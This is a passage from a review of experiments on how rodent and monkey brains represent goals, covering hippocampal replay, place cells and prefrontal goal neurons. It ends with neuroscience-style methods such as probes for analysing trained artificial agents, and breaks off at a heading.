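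Silencing the nucleus reuniens with light in four rats weakened the goal state in CA1. A decoder's accuracy in identifying the set of goals fell from 72.8% to 65.6% (chance was 50%). Neither position decoding nor the rats' performance changed significantly. The rats were 89.5% correct without silencing and 86.5% correct with it.

The rats could therefore do the task with a weaker goal state. Golipour and colleagues add that hippocampal lesions leave performance on this maze intact, but disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex impairs it. They suggest that the goal state in CA1 helps a rat plan its journey before it sets off, which may matter more in complicated surroundings than on a straight track.

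### A richer goal and the same place cells

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, directly varied the value of two goals. A rat in a round arena could choose either of two unmarked zones and had to wait there for two seconds. A food pellet then dropped from above and rolled to an unpredictable spot, and the rat had to find it. Because the rat ate elsewhere, place cell activity in the zone could not be a response to eating.

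In some sessions, one zone released three pellets and the other released one. In others, one zone released one pellet and the other released nothing. The rats went more often to the zone that released more, and they changed their preference when the experimenters swapped the amounts.

The place cells did not reflect this preference. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 104 of them in six rats, and neither the position of the cells' fields nor their firing rates depended on how much food a zone produced. Some cells with no field in a zone fired more when the rat waited there. At one goal their median rate was 0.33 spikes per second, compared with 0.10 in a similar non-goal zone. But this extra firing was no stronger at the richer goal.

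Duvelle and colleagues recorded 29 cells repeatedly, and none consistently changed its firing in the same direction when one zone's output rose to three pellets. However, 25% of the cells tested changed their firing significantly at least once. Researchers who record each cell only once could mistake such fluctuations for value coding.

Other researchers do report effects of reward on place cells. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* finds that place fields cluster near rewarded places and that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area influence this clustering. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (O'Keefe and Krupic, 2021) cites a study in which the firing of 15% of CA1 cells reflected the value of a reward and the rat's choices, though the study did not test whether this depended on location.

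Differences in the animals' routes may explain part of the conflict. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* notes that place fields have usually clustered around goals when animals repeated the same paths, but not when they had to plan new ones. Duvelle and colleagues' rats approached the zones from wherever they had found the last pellet.

Duvelle and colleagues' results show that a goal-related signal can occur without depending on the goal's value, but they don't show that place cells specify a destination. The extra firing occurred when the rat was already waiting in the goal zone, not when it was running through it. They suggest the firing may confirm that the animal has reached a goal.

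### Cells that follow the reward

Gauthier and Tank found a small group of cells whose firing fields moved with the reward. Their mice ran on a wheel through a repeating four-metre virtual corridor. Water arrived at 366 centimetres in some blocks and at 166 centimetres in others, and nothing in the corridor marked either place. Among cells in CA1 and the neighbouring subiculum that had fields in both conditions, 4.2% fired near the water wherever it was. The fields of most other cells stayed in place or changed apparently at random.

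Another group of mice alternated between two corridors that looked different. Place cells changed their fields unpredictably between corridors, but cells that fired near the reward in one corridor also fired near the reward in the other if they stayed active there. This is unusual, since O'Keefe and Krupic's review found that responses to goals nearly always depended on the goal's location.

Later work complicates the idea that a dedicated group of cells encodes reward location. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in the dorsal (upper) part of CA1, different cells anticipated the reward when its location changed, while in the intermediate part the same cells anticipated several reward locations. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* finds that the cells active near a reward belong to a longer sequence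 that extends from one reward to the next. If so, these cells track the animal's progress relative to the reward as well as the reward's location.

About a third of Gauthier and Tank's reward cells fired before the water in both locations, so they could not have been responding to the taste. Licking doesn't explain their activity either, since licking increased more than fourfold after the water arrived, while their activity fell by nearly half. Some of the cells became active one or two seconds before the mouse began to slow down, and the group as a whole stayed quiet when mice slowed to rest.

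The mice sometimes slowed and licked where they had received water in other blocks. In one session the cells were less than half as active there as at the current reward location, and the difference across all the mice was even greater. In the ten-well maze, by contrast, the signal was as clear for a mistaken destination as for a correct one. Gauthier and Tank suggest that the activity of the mouse cells may reflect the animal's confidence that a reward is near, which would make it closer to a signal of expected reward than of a target.

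The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a mouse in the corridor passes both places on every lap and can lick at the old one in case it still gives reward, while a rat that runs to the wrong well has committed to the trip. Gauthier and Tank also kept the reward size constant, so it is unclear whether the cells would have fired more for a larger drop.

### Reward, licking, time and block

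Unrewarded tests help to separate goal signals from responses to food. In *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in CA1 and the medial orbitofrontal cortex while rats learned two hidden food locations that changed every day. Before and after each day's learning, the rats explored the maze for about 25 minutes without food. Some neurons in both regions fired most near the old goals beforehand and near the new ones afterwards, and this updating was more prominent in the orbitofrontal cortex. The updating can't have been a response to eating, but because the neurons fired when the rat was near a goal, it is better evidence of memory for goals than of a signal for where the rat is heading.

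An experimenter can rule out licking as an explanation by decoding the destination before departure, since licking at one well doesn't reveal which well comes next. Returning to an earlier set of goals, as Golipour and colleagues did, can rule out steady drift over time, but blocks still differ in other ways because each set of goals also determines where a rat stops and how long its journeys are. Only trials where the rat goes somewhere unexpected within a block can show whether the activity follows the rat's target.

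The ten-well experiment dealt with most of these problems, but it did not vary how much water each well gave. A follow-up experiment could train rats with equal amounts of water at every well, then triple the amount at one well and let the rats choose freely, as in Duvelle and colleagues' arena. If the orbitofrontal signal specifies a place, a decoder trained before the change should still identify each rat's destination. If the signal depends on value, the decoder should confuse the richer well with others or fail to recognize it.

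## Hippocampal sequences as evidence of planning

Orbitofrontal activity can reveal which well a rat will visit next, but it doesn't show that the rat considered a route before setting off. Replay, the brief sequences of place cell activity in a resting rat, may be better evidence, because these sequences often trace paths to other parts of the maze. Researchers disagree about whether the rat uses the sequences to decide where to go.

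### Decoding a path

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, first mapped how often each place cell fired at each location while their rats were running. They then looked for moments when a rat was still and many cells fired together. Most of the sequences they found coincided with sharp-wave ripples, which are brief, fast oscillations in the electrical activity of the hippocampus. They divided each burst of firing into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds and calculated how well each location x would explain the spikes in a window:

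P(x | spikes) ∝ f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × e^(−τ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …))

Here f₁(x) is the first cell's usual firing rate at x, n₁ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and τ is the length of the window. Suppose cell A usually fires 20 times a second at one well and once a second in a far corner, while cell B does the reverse. If A fires twice in a window and B is silent, the well is 20² = 400 times as likely as the corner. (The last factor is the same for both places, because the two rates add up to 21 in each.)

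A decoder outputs positions even when the spikes are random, so researchers also need criteria for what counts as a path. Pfeiffer and Foster required successive positions to be less than 20 centimetres apart and the whole path to cover at least 40 centimetres. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts in each session met these criteria, and shuffled data rarely produced paths that met them. The average sequence lasted about a tenth of a second, and the longest covered about two metres.

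The proportion of bursts that qualify depends heavily on the decoder. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, used a decoder that allows for both smooth movement and sudden jumps, and found continuous spatial content in about 95% of ripples. A simpler decoder with no model of movement assigned over 90% of ripples to the same part of the maze as the first decoder did, so the locations were probably not artifacts of the movement model.

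Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat is moving, when the hippocampus has a rhythm called theta, with 6 to 12 cycles a second. In each cycle, activity usually passes from cells with fields at or behind the rat to cells with fields ahead of it (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*). These theta sweeps cover less distance than replay, but they recur several times a second, so a rat could use them to steer.

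### The home well

In Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, four rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena with 36 wells in the floor. The milk alternated between a home well, which stayed the same all day, and a randomly chosen well. The rats took quicker and shorter routes to the home well than to the random wells, so they evidently remembered where it was and couldn't detect the milk in the others.

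When a rat paused away from home, the decoded path usually started at the rat and was more likely to end at the home well than at any other. The rats had spent more time at some other wells that appeared much less in the sequences, so familiarity doesn't explain the bias toward home. When the rat was at home, the random well that had just given milk didn't stand out in the same way.

The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take more closely than the path it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home began at a different well. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences still matched its upcoming path and represented the home well less strongly.

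Pfeiffer and Foster understandably interpreted these hippocampal sequences as planning. The sequences traced routes to a remembered place from new starting points, just before the rats needed them, and the routes changed when the rats were about to do something else. Simple playback of earlier runs would not produce this pattern.

But the home well also supplied about half of all the milk and was the only place where a rat could confidently expect some, so the sequences might favour it because of its value or its history of reward. That explanation fits the trips elsewhere less well. However, a rat might first decide where to go and then produce a matching sequence that had no influence on the decision.

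### Replay of places the rats did not choose

In 2019, Carey and colleagues studied replay in four rats that chose between food on one side of a T-shaped maze and water on the other. The rats were short of food on some days and of water on others. They tended to choose food when hungry and water when thirsty, but their replay shifted towards the side they chose less often. The shift was already there when the rats rested before each day's session, so that day's runs could not have caused it.

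Gillespie and colleagues note that Carey and colleagues found no trial-by-trial relationship between replay and what the animal did next. The two should be related even if the animal replays an option in order to reject it.

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task to separate past rewards from future choices more clearly. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. On each trial, a rat had to wait with its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, so it had plenty of time to plan. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards from that arm, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

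During the search, the previously rewarded arm made up about 20% of the replay of distant arms before a choice, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The arm that the rat was about to choose appeared significantly more often than chance in only two of the four rats, and the arm it had just visited appeared less often than chance. The old goal still dominated replay after the rats had found the new one and were returning to it reliably. The rats stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials, but extra replay of it lasted through two further changes of goal.

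As in the ten-well maze, the rats' errors were informative. If rats need to replay an arm to choose it, they should replay the correct arm less before a mistake. Gillespie and colleagues found no consistent reduction. Replaying the old goal did not make a rat any more or less likely to visit it, which counts against the idea that replay helped the rats avoid it.

Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to preserve memories, especially of places that have often been rewarded or that the animal hasn't visited lately. Consistent with this, replay of the current goal increased as the rat collected more rewards there. The replay of the home well that Pfeiffer and Foster observed may therefore reflect repeated reward there rather than a plan to go there. Replay may carry information about a task without specifying the next destination, much like the signal that Golipour and colleagues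 found in the hippocampus for the set of rewarded wells.

Even so, these rats were highly trained in a familiar maze, and choosing one of eight known arms may not require much planning. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found evidence that replay in people serves planning and memory preservation at different times. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After feedback, replay favoured paths that people had visited less in the recent past. Gillespie and colleagues found similar replay in their rats, but before a choice rather than after feedback.

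### Replay as value updating

Mattar and Daw proposed in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018) that animals use replay to update values. TD learning normally corrects values only as the animal moves through the world. In Mattar and Daw's model, the animal can also correct the value of an action by replaying it, and it should start with the corrections that will bring the most reward.

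The benefit of replaying a step is the product of gain and need. Gain is how much the replay would improve the animal's choices at that place, and need reflects how much the animal expects to be there in future. If the animal expects never to revisit a maze, replaying a step from it has no benefit, even if the gain is large, because the need is zero.

The five-cell corridor shows why replay might run backwards after a reward. Suppose an agent has just learned that the right-hand cell is worth 1, while every other value is still 0. With γ at 0.9 and full corrections, replaying the step from the fourth cell to the fifth raises the fourth cell's value to 0.9. Replaying the earlier steps in reverse order raises the third, second and first cells to 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. Replaying the same four steps forwards would change only the fourth cell's value. Forward replay becomes more useful when the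 agent is about to set off and the places ahead matter most.

Backward replay responds to reward. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reports that, on a familiar track, backward replay became about four times as frequent at one end when that end gave more reward than the other. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* links predicted reward to joint reactivation of the hippocampus and striatum. That reactivation could reinforce learned values, but it could also come from replaying the paths the animals took most often.

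The model doesn't easily explain the experiments in which replay didn't favour the current goal. Gillespie and colleagues argue that their rats' choices changed much faster than the content of replay, so replay probably wasn't providing the updates behind those choices. In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) also object that to choose the most useful update, the brain would have to know its effect on behaviour before making it.

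Mattar and Daw also assumed that the animal knows its environment. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extended their model to animals that are uncertain about their environment. In one example, an agent knows that one option gives a reward 51% of the time and estimates, with great uncertainty, that another does so about 50% of the time. The original model prioritises replaying the first option, whereas the extended model prioritises the second because trying it might reveal that it is better. This might explain some replay of arms that rats hadn't visited lately, but it less naturally explains why rats keep replaying an old goal after finding a new one.

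### Replay as thinking before acting

Value updating need not affect the next choice, but in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), replay can change what an agent does immediately. The agent is an artificial neural network that has to find a hidden reward in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible within 20 seconds. At each point it can take a step in 400 milliseconds or imagine a path of up to eight steps in 120 milliseconds. After imagining a path, the network receives the path and whether it reached the goal as inputs.

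The agent learned through training when imagining a path was worth the time, and it imagined paths more often when it was far from the goal or had just started a trip. The 94 people who performed the same task also took longer to think in these situations. The average correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's tendency to imagine a path was modest, at 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after Jensen and colleagues controlled for distance to the goal.

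After the agent studied by Jensen and colleagues imagined a path, it was more likely to take that path's first step if the path reached the goal and less likely if it failed. They could establish this because they could control the trained network directly, as other researchers have done with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When they forced the agent to imagine paths, it then took shorter routes. The improvement was much weaker when the network didn't receive the results of the imagined paths.

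Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze with movable walls. The rats' next move matched the start of a replayed path more often if the path reached the home well without crossing a wall. When the rats replayed several paths before setting off, the later ones were more likely to reach home. This fits the idea that each replay improved the next, but a rat might also be more likely to stop replaying once it had found a good path.

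An important advantage of this model is that replay can influence a choice without matching it, so a rat rejecting a path it has just replayed is no longer evidence against planning. But if replaying an unrewarded path makes a rat less likely to take it, Gillespie and colleagues should have seen fewer visits to the old goal after rats replayed it, and they did not. The model may still describe what rats do in an unfamiliar maze.

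### Replay as memory driven by context

Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation of hippocampal sequences that involves neither planning nor values. In their account, as an animal moves, its brain links each experience to a context, a gradually changing blend of present and recent experiences. These links form faster for novel and rewarding experiences. When the animal rests, its surroundings bring one experience to mind. That experience revives its context, which brings another experience to mind.

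This produces coherent paths because neighbouring experiences have similar contexts. Suppose a rat has passed places A, B, C and D in order. If it recalls C, the revived context will usually favour B or D over A, and the place recalled next will favour its own neighbours. The model doesn't repeat a place within a sequence, so replay tends to keep moving in one direction. Replay can also join parts of different runs into a path the animal has never taken.

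In Zhou and colleagues' model of replay, rewarded places appear often because the animal has encoded them strongly. Well-rehearsed experiences become less likely to start a sequence, which helps to explain why replay sometimes favors experiences other than what the animal has been doing most. Zhou and colleagues reproduced many findings about replay with a single set of parameters, though they aimed to match general patterns rather than exact numbers. They also had to assume the process that makes well-rehearsed experiences less likely to start a sequence, because its biological basis is uncertain.

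The memory account explains Carey's and Gillespie's results more easily than the other two. Pfeiffer and Foster's results are harder for it to explain, because the sequences changed with the rat's next destination. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledged that a context representing the goal might explain some of this. If so, the goal would shape replay but would not be chosen through it.

### Sweeps towards the goal

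Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that rats might plan in theta sweeps instead. Yu and colleagues examined this using Ormond and O'Keefe's recordings from the maze of rising platforms, where rats often have to face or move away from the goal. Across 137,651 sweeps in five rats, goal direction had the strongest influence on the sweeps, followed by movement direction and then head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards, towards the goal behind it.

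The sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after Yu and colleagues allowed for distance. The length of the sweeps made no difference. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* similarly reports that sequences reached further ahead as rats learned a reward's location, whether or not the rat then chose correctly.

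Yu and colleagues found the same tendency in Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings. The sweeps pointed towards the home well even while rats were searching for a random one, but about twice as strongly when they were heading home. The result therefore probably does not depend on the unusual platform maze.

Yu and colleagues also found 537 replay events on the platforms when the rats were at least 50 centimetres from the goal. These sequences tended to run towards the goal, although the animals could not walk straight there and the sequences didn't follow the rats' head direction. The researchers suggest that the brain builds replay by linking the paths of earlier theta sweeps. This could explain how a rat replays a direct route it has never taken.

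This is good evidence that the hippocampus represents the direction of a goal, but weaker evidence that it represents a plan. The direction of a sweep did not predict the rat's next movement. A rat on this maze needs to choose a sequence of platforms, and the direction of the goal doesn't specify one, though it could help the rat compare the available platforms.

When the goal moved, the sweeps favoured the new location. But the rats had only one goal at a time, as in Ormond and O'Keefe's own analysis, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the sweeps tracked the goal or its value.

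### Changing the content of a sequence

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, and Jensen and colleagues point out that an animal's intentions and past experience can affect what it replays.

Experimenters have disrupted ripples by electrically stimulating the hippocampus as soon as they detect one. Pfeiffer and Foster cite studies in which disrupting ripples during sleep impaired learning. Disrupting them in awake rats impaired working memory but not memory for fixed locations. These experiments show that activity during ripples matters, but they remove the whole event without replacing the path it represents with another. A rat might do worse because it has lost a plan or a memory of where it has just been.

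*Biasing the content of hippocampal replay during sleep* shows that experimenters can also influence what is replayed. But a sleeping animal isn't about to choose a path, so this doesn't test planning. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal while the hippocampus isn't working, so success on a task that requires a new route doesn't by itself show that the animal needed replay.

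In a direct test, a rat would choose between two equally distant wells that had given the same amount of water equally often. Just before the rat set off, the experimenter would replace a sequence towards one well with a sequence towards the other. If the rat then went to the second well more often, the content of the sequence must have influenced its choice.

The three accounts predict different results for this experiment. In Jensen and colleagues' model, an imposed sequence should make the rat more likely to take that path if it leads to a known reward, and less likely if it leads to an empty well. Mattar and Daw's model predicts little change if the rat's values are already accurate, because the replay would have nothing to correct. On the memory account, the rat's next choice need not change, but the rat might later remember the replayed path better.

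The experimenter would also have to stimulate the same cells on other trials in an order that doesn't form a path. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the rat changed its choice because of where the sequence led or because the stimulation disturbed the hippocampus.

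## Prefrontal recordings during tasks with several steps

A rat following a replayed path is heading for the first turn, the places along the way and the destination all at once. In a task with several steps, an experimenter can vary these separately, changing which first step leads to the same destination or which hand movement the same first step requires. Researchers have mostly used such tasks to study the prefrontal cortex, where some neurons distinguish the final goal from the next step towards it.

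### A cursor in a maze

Saito, Mushiake and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, trained monkeys to move a cursor through a maze on a screen, one step at a time. The cursor started in the centre. A red square marked the final goal for one second, then disappeared. A second later an obstacle could block part of the maze, and a second after that the cursor changed colour as a signal to start. The goal was usually three steps away, and the monkey got fruit juice when the cursor reached it.

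A monkey can reach a goal at the top right by going up first or right first, and going up first can also lead to a goal at the top left. Suppose a neuron fires 15 times a second whenever the goal is at the top right, whichever step comes first, and 5 times a second otherwise. That neuron is selective for the final goal. If it instead fires 15 times a second whenever the monkey plans to go up first, whatever the final goal is, it is selective for the immediate goal, the position the monkey plans to reach first.

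The monkey moved the cursor by twisting handles with its forearms. Each arm could turn two ways, which gave four movements for the four cursor directions. After each block of 48 trials, the experimenters changed which movement produced which direction.

Saito and colleagues found neurons of both kinds in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, while the monkeys waited to move. Neither kind reflected the arm movement the monkey was about to make. *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* (Sakamoto, Katori and colleagues, 2013) reports recordings from 887 neurons in the same area. Of these, 259 (29%) were selective for the final goal only, and another 148 (17%) were selective for the final goal at first and for the immediate goal later.

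Other neurons represented later parts of the plan. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, which presents a model of these experiments, describes groups of prefrontal neurons that were each selective for one cursor movement at one step, such as "left at the third step". Several of these groups were active together before the monkey moved. Neurons in the primary motor cortex mostly reflected the arm movements.

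### The switch to the next step

Sakamoto, Mushiake and colleagues studied when neurons switch from representing the final goal to representing the immediate one in *Discharge Synchrony during the Transition of Behavioral Goal Representations* (2008). In 21 pairs of neurons that tended to fire together, the switch came on average 1.54 seconds after the red square appeared, almost half a second before any obstacle could appear. The monkeys had therefore probably begun to plan a preferred route without waiting to see whether it was open.

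The two neurons in a pair also fired at the same moment more often than expected from their firing rates. This extra synchrony began about 1.40 seconds after the red square appeared and peaked at 1.62 seconds. Pairs that kept representing the final goal showed synchrony throughout the wait, without a clear peak.

In the 2013 recordings, each switching neuron's spikes also became less evenly spaced before the switch and more evenly spaced after it. The average firing rate was 5.7 spikes a second both at the start of the trial and before the switch. In the researchers' simulated networks, firing became similarly irregular as a pattern of activity lost its stability and was about to be replaced by another. The simulation is a plausible account of how the activity could change, but it doesn't establish that synchrony or irregularity causes the change.

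The switch also complicates decoding. If a neuron fires most for a goal at the top right early in the wait and for an upward first step later, a decoder trained on the early activity could give wrong results when applied to the later activity.

### A chosen object and the comparison behind it

A goal can be an object instead of a place. In *Encoding Goals but Not Abstract Magnitude in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Genovesio, Tsujimoto and Wise (2012) showed monkeys a red square and a blue circle, one after the other. The monkeys had to choose the shape that had appeared farther from the centre of the screen in one task, and the shape that had stayed on the screen longer in another.

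*Event- and time-dependent decline of outcome information in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes how the distance task separated the choice from the movement. The two shapes reappeared on the left and right of the screen only when the monkey was allowed to respond, so until then it could decide on the red square without knowing which way to reach.

Genovesio and colleagues found separate neurons for relative distance, relative duration and the chosen shape, mixed together in the same region. According to *Interference between Space and Time Estimations*, 92% of the goal-selective neurons preferred the same shape in the distance task, the duration task and a third task, where the monkey only had to match a shape it had seen earlier. A neuron that preferred red would therefore respond when red had been farther, when red had lasted longer, and when red was the match. The signals for distance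 and duration faded soon after the decision, while the goal signal lasted until the monkey could respond.

So the brain can keep a record of its choice without keeping the comparison that led to it. This resembles separating a target from its value, but the magnitudes being compared were distances and durations. A goal neuron whose firing doesn't depend on distance or duration might still respond to the amount of juice on offer.

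Some goal signals concern goals the monkey is not currently pursuing. Genovesio, Tsujimoto and colleagues (2014), in *Autonomous Encoding of Irrelevant Goals and Outcomes by Prefrontal Cortex Neurons*, report that prefrontal neurons also encoded goals and outcomes irrelevant to the task. Each trial used a new, random pair of distances, so remembering an earlier choice could not help the monkey with the next one.

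### Progress towards four goals

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, gave mice identical water rewards at four places in a maze of nine platforms. The mice had to visit the places in order (A, B, C, D) and then start again at A. Most of the mice learned 40 loops, each with the rewards on different platforms. With experience, they often took the shortest route from D back to A on the first round of a new loop. They had not yet made that trip in the new loop, so they must have learned the general pattern.

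In the medial frontal cortex, near the midline of the brain, 74% of the neurons tracked the mouse's progress towards the next goal. One neuron might fire in the last third of every trip and another in the middle third, wherever the mouse was going. The neurons' activity stretched or shrank to fit the length of the trip, and simple responses to speed, acceleration, elapsed time or distance did not explain this pattern.

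Value rises as a reward gets closer, but a neuron that fires halfway through both a four-second trip and a twelve-second trip is not tracking value discounted by time. If γ is 0.9 per second and only the next reward counts, the mouse's position halfway through the four-second trip is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward is two seconds away. Halfway through the twelve-second trip, the reward is six seconds away and the position is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. The neuron could still be tracking value if the brain discounted rewards by progress instead of time.

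Progress neurons fire in much the same way on the trips to all four goals, so a decoder using only their activity could detect that the mouse had nearly reached a goal, but not which one.

Some neurons also preferred one part of the loop, such as the trip from B to C. When the rewards moved to new platforms, only 24% kept their preference, about as many as expected by chance. When the original loop returned later in the day, 78% did. To explain this, El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each neuron fires at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step, such as getting water at platform 1.

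A neuron that fires one trip after the mouse gets water at platform 1 will fire at goal B if platform 1 is goal A, and at goal D if platform 1 is goal C. Because the loop has four trips, the same activity also indicates that the mouse is due back at platform 1 in three more trips. With a group of neurons for every possible step, the brain could represent the whole upcoming route at once.

The evidence for fixed timing is good, but it shows only a tendency. El-Gaby and colleagues estimated each neuron's reference step and timing from some loops, then tested the estimate in another loop. It held for 39% of the neurons that preferred one part of the loop, compared with 25% expected by chance.

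El-Gaby and colleagues then tested whether the activity predicted what a mouse would do. A mouse that went through platform 2 on the last round of the loop will probably do so again, so a memory of past choices could also predict the next one. They therefore controlled for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds. Stronger firing at a neuron's usual moment still predicted a return to that neuron's reference step, sometimes tens of seconds later, but firing at other moments did not. The result also held for places on the route that gave no water, so expecting water there can't explain it.

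### Monkeys and rodents compared

The activity of the mouse neurons, like that of the monkey neurons for "left at the third step", can represent several future steps together. But the monkeys planned before moving, from a goal they had just seen, while the mice repeated a route. The mouse neurons also tracked the time since an earlier step, which would be of little use to a monkey that gets a new goal on each trial and always starts from the centre.

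The monkey maze experiments did not test for neurons like the mouse progress neurons. The closest finding comes from monkeys that steered through a virtual scene towards a remembered target. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* reports that, of three areas, the prefrontal cortex had the largest share of neurons tuned to quantities the monkey could not see directly, such as the distance to the target. Distance is not the same as progress, because a monkey two metres from its target may be halfway through one journey and near the end of another.

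*Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences* reports a signal that is easier to confuse with value. In the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and reward, 72% of progress-related responses grew stronger as a monkey advanced through a sequence it had chosen for itself, and value would normally grow over the same steps.

Other rodent experiments found less goal information in the prefrontal cortex. In one, rats had to hold their noses in a port for about three seconds while remembering which of three places would give a reward. They could be waiting at any of three ports and did not yet know which route would open, so neither their position nor their next movement revealed the goal. *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* reports that the usual kinds of goal-selective activity were missing from the medial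 prefrontal cortex during this wait. The main analysis covered only 249 neurons in three rats, but the task controlled for position and movement unusually well. Golipour and colleagues similarly found that prefrontal activity distinguished sets of goals but did not predict which well a rat would visit next.

### Reward, movement and attention

Expected reward affects neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex (Leon and Shadlen, 1999, *Effect of Expected Reward Magnitude on the Response of Neurons*). In the cursor maze, though, every final goal earned juice and was usually three steps away, so their values should have been similar. Two equally long routes to the same juice also have the same value, yet immediate-goal neurons fired differently depending on the first step. The experimenters did not vary the amount of juice to check this further. Reward may still shape these neurons during training,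 and *Emergence of prefrontal goal-codes* (2015) presents a model in which goal codes develop through value learning.

The activity probably did not reflect preparation of a particular arm movement, because the hand rules changed, and the monkeys' eye movements did not explain it either. But the immediate goal always lay in the direction the cursor was about to move, so a neuron might represent that direction rather than the goal's location.

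Other experiments separate a choice from the movement that carries it out. In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, Charlton and Goris (2024) had monkeys judge ambiguous images, and a prefrontal population represented first the judgement and then the movement that would report it. In *Contributions of orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortices to economic choice* (2014), the activity of lateral prefrontal neurons reflected the early stages of turning a chosen juice into an action. This activity could follow from the orbitofrontal signal for the chosen juice.

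A final-goal neuron could be holding a memory of where the red square had been, but an immediate-goal neuron could not, because the red square never marked the first step. Attention is harder to rule out. A monkey probably attends to the place where it will move the cursor next, and it can do so without moving its eyes. To separate attention from the goal, an experimenter could have the monkey watch one position for a signal while it planned to move the cursor to another. If the neurons encode goals, their activity should follow the planned move.

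Errors would also help, as they did in the ten-well maze. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026) reports a study in which monkeys saw a number and had to make that many hand movements. Neurons in a parietal area were tuned to the intended number before the monkeys began moving. When the monkeys made too many or too few movements, the decoded number was wrong in the same direction, so the activity followed the monkey's intention more closely than the instruction. However, a plan for four movements also differs from a plan for two in effort and in the delay before reward.

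### Few interventions

In the classic delayed-response task, a monkey watches an experimenter hide food in one of two wells, waits behind a screen for several seconds and then chooses a well. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that monkeys with lesions in the dorsolateral (upper outer) part of this region are severely impaired at the task. They may have lost the memory of the goal, the ability to remember anything during a delay, or the ability to ignore distractions.

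*Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* reports that, in healthy monkeys, sustained activity during the delay was missing on trials that ended in an error and on trials without reward. The activity might be necessary for a correct choice, or a drop in motivation might cause both the missing activity and the error.

Redirecting an animal by changing its prefrontal activity would be much better evidence, but the recordings suggest that this would be difficult. Basile, Gerbella and colleagues (2025) found in *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* that some parts of the monkey's ventrolateral prefrontal cortex specialize in goals and others in images, which could at least help an experimenter choose where to intervene. Timing would also matter, because *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* reports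 that neurons change their selectivity during the distance and duration tasks that Genovesio and colleagues used.

El-Gaby and colleagues propose an experiment that would meet these requirements. An experimenter would identify neurons that fire one trip after a mouse passes a particular platform, then use light to increase their activity at that point in the loop. If the model is right, the mouse should be more likely to return to that platform three trips later, long after the light is turned off. Stimulating the same neurons at another point in the loop should not have this effect.

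## Neuroscience-style recordings of trained artificial agents

El-Gaby and colleagues' proposed experiment requires finding the right neurons among those the electrodes reach. In an artificial network, an experimenter can read every unit directly at every step and repeat exactly the same situation as often as needed. The experimenter can also freeze the weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts, so that they don't change during the recording. But even a complete recording doesn't show what the activity represents, so researchers have borrowed methods from neuroscience to interpret it.

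### Tuning curves, population comparisons and probes

A tuning curve plots one unit's average activity against one variable, such as distance from an exit. Tuning curves become less useful as more units are recorded, a problem that *Representational maps in the brain* also describes in recordings from rodents.

Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of activity across many units. Suppose two units have activities of (3, 1) in state A, (6, 2) in state B and (−1, 3) in state C. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for A and B, because their activities are in the same proportion, and 0 for A and C. If A and B have the same value while A and C call for the same action, these units group states by value rather than action.

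A probe can find a variable that is spread over many units, but because the probe is itself trained, it may succeed by learning something the network doesn't represent. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which the network was unlikely to represent. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorizing the labels.

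### The first recordings

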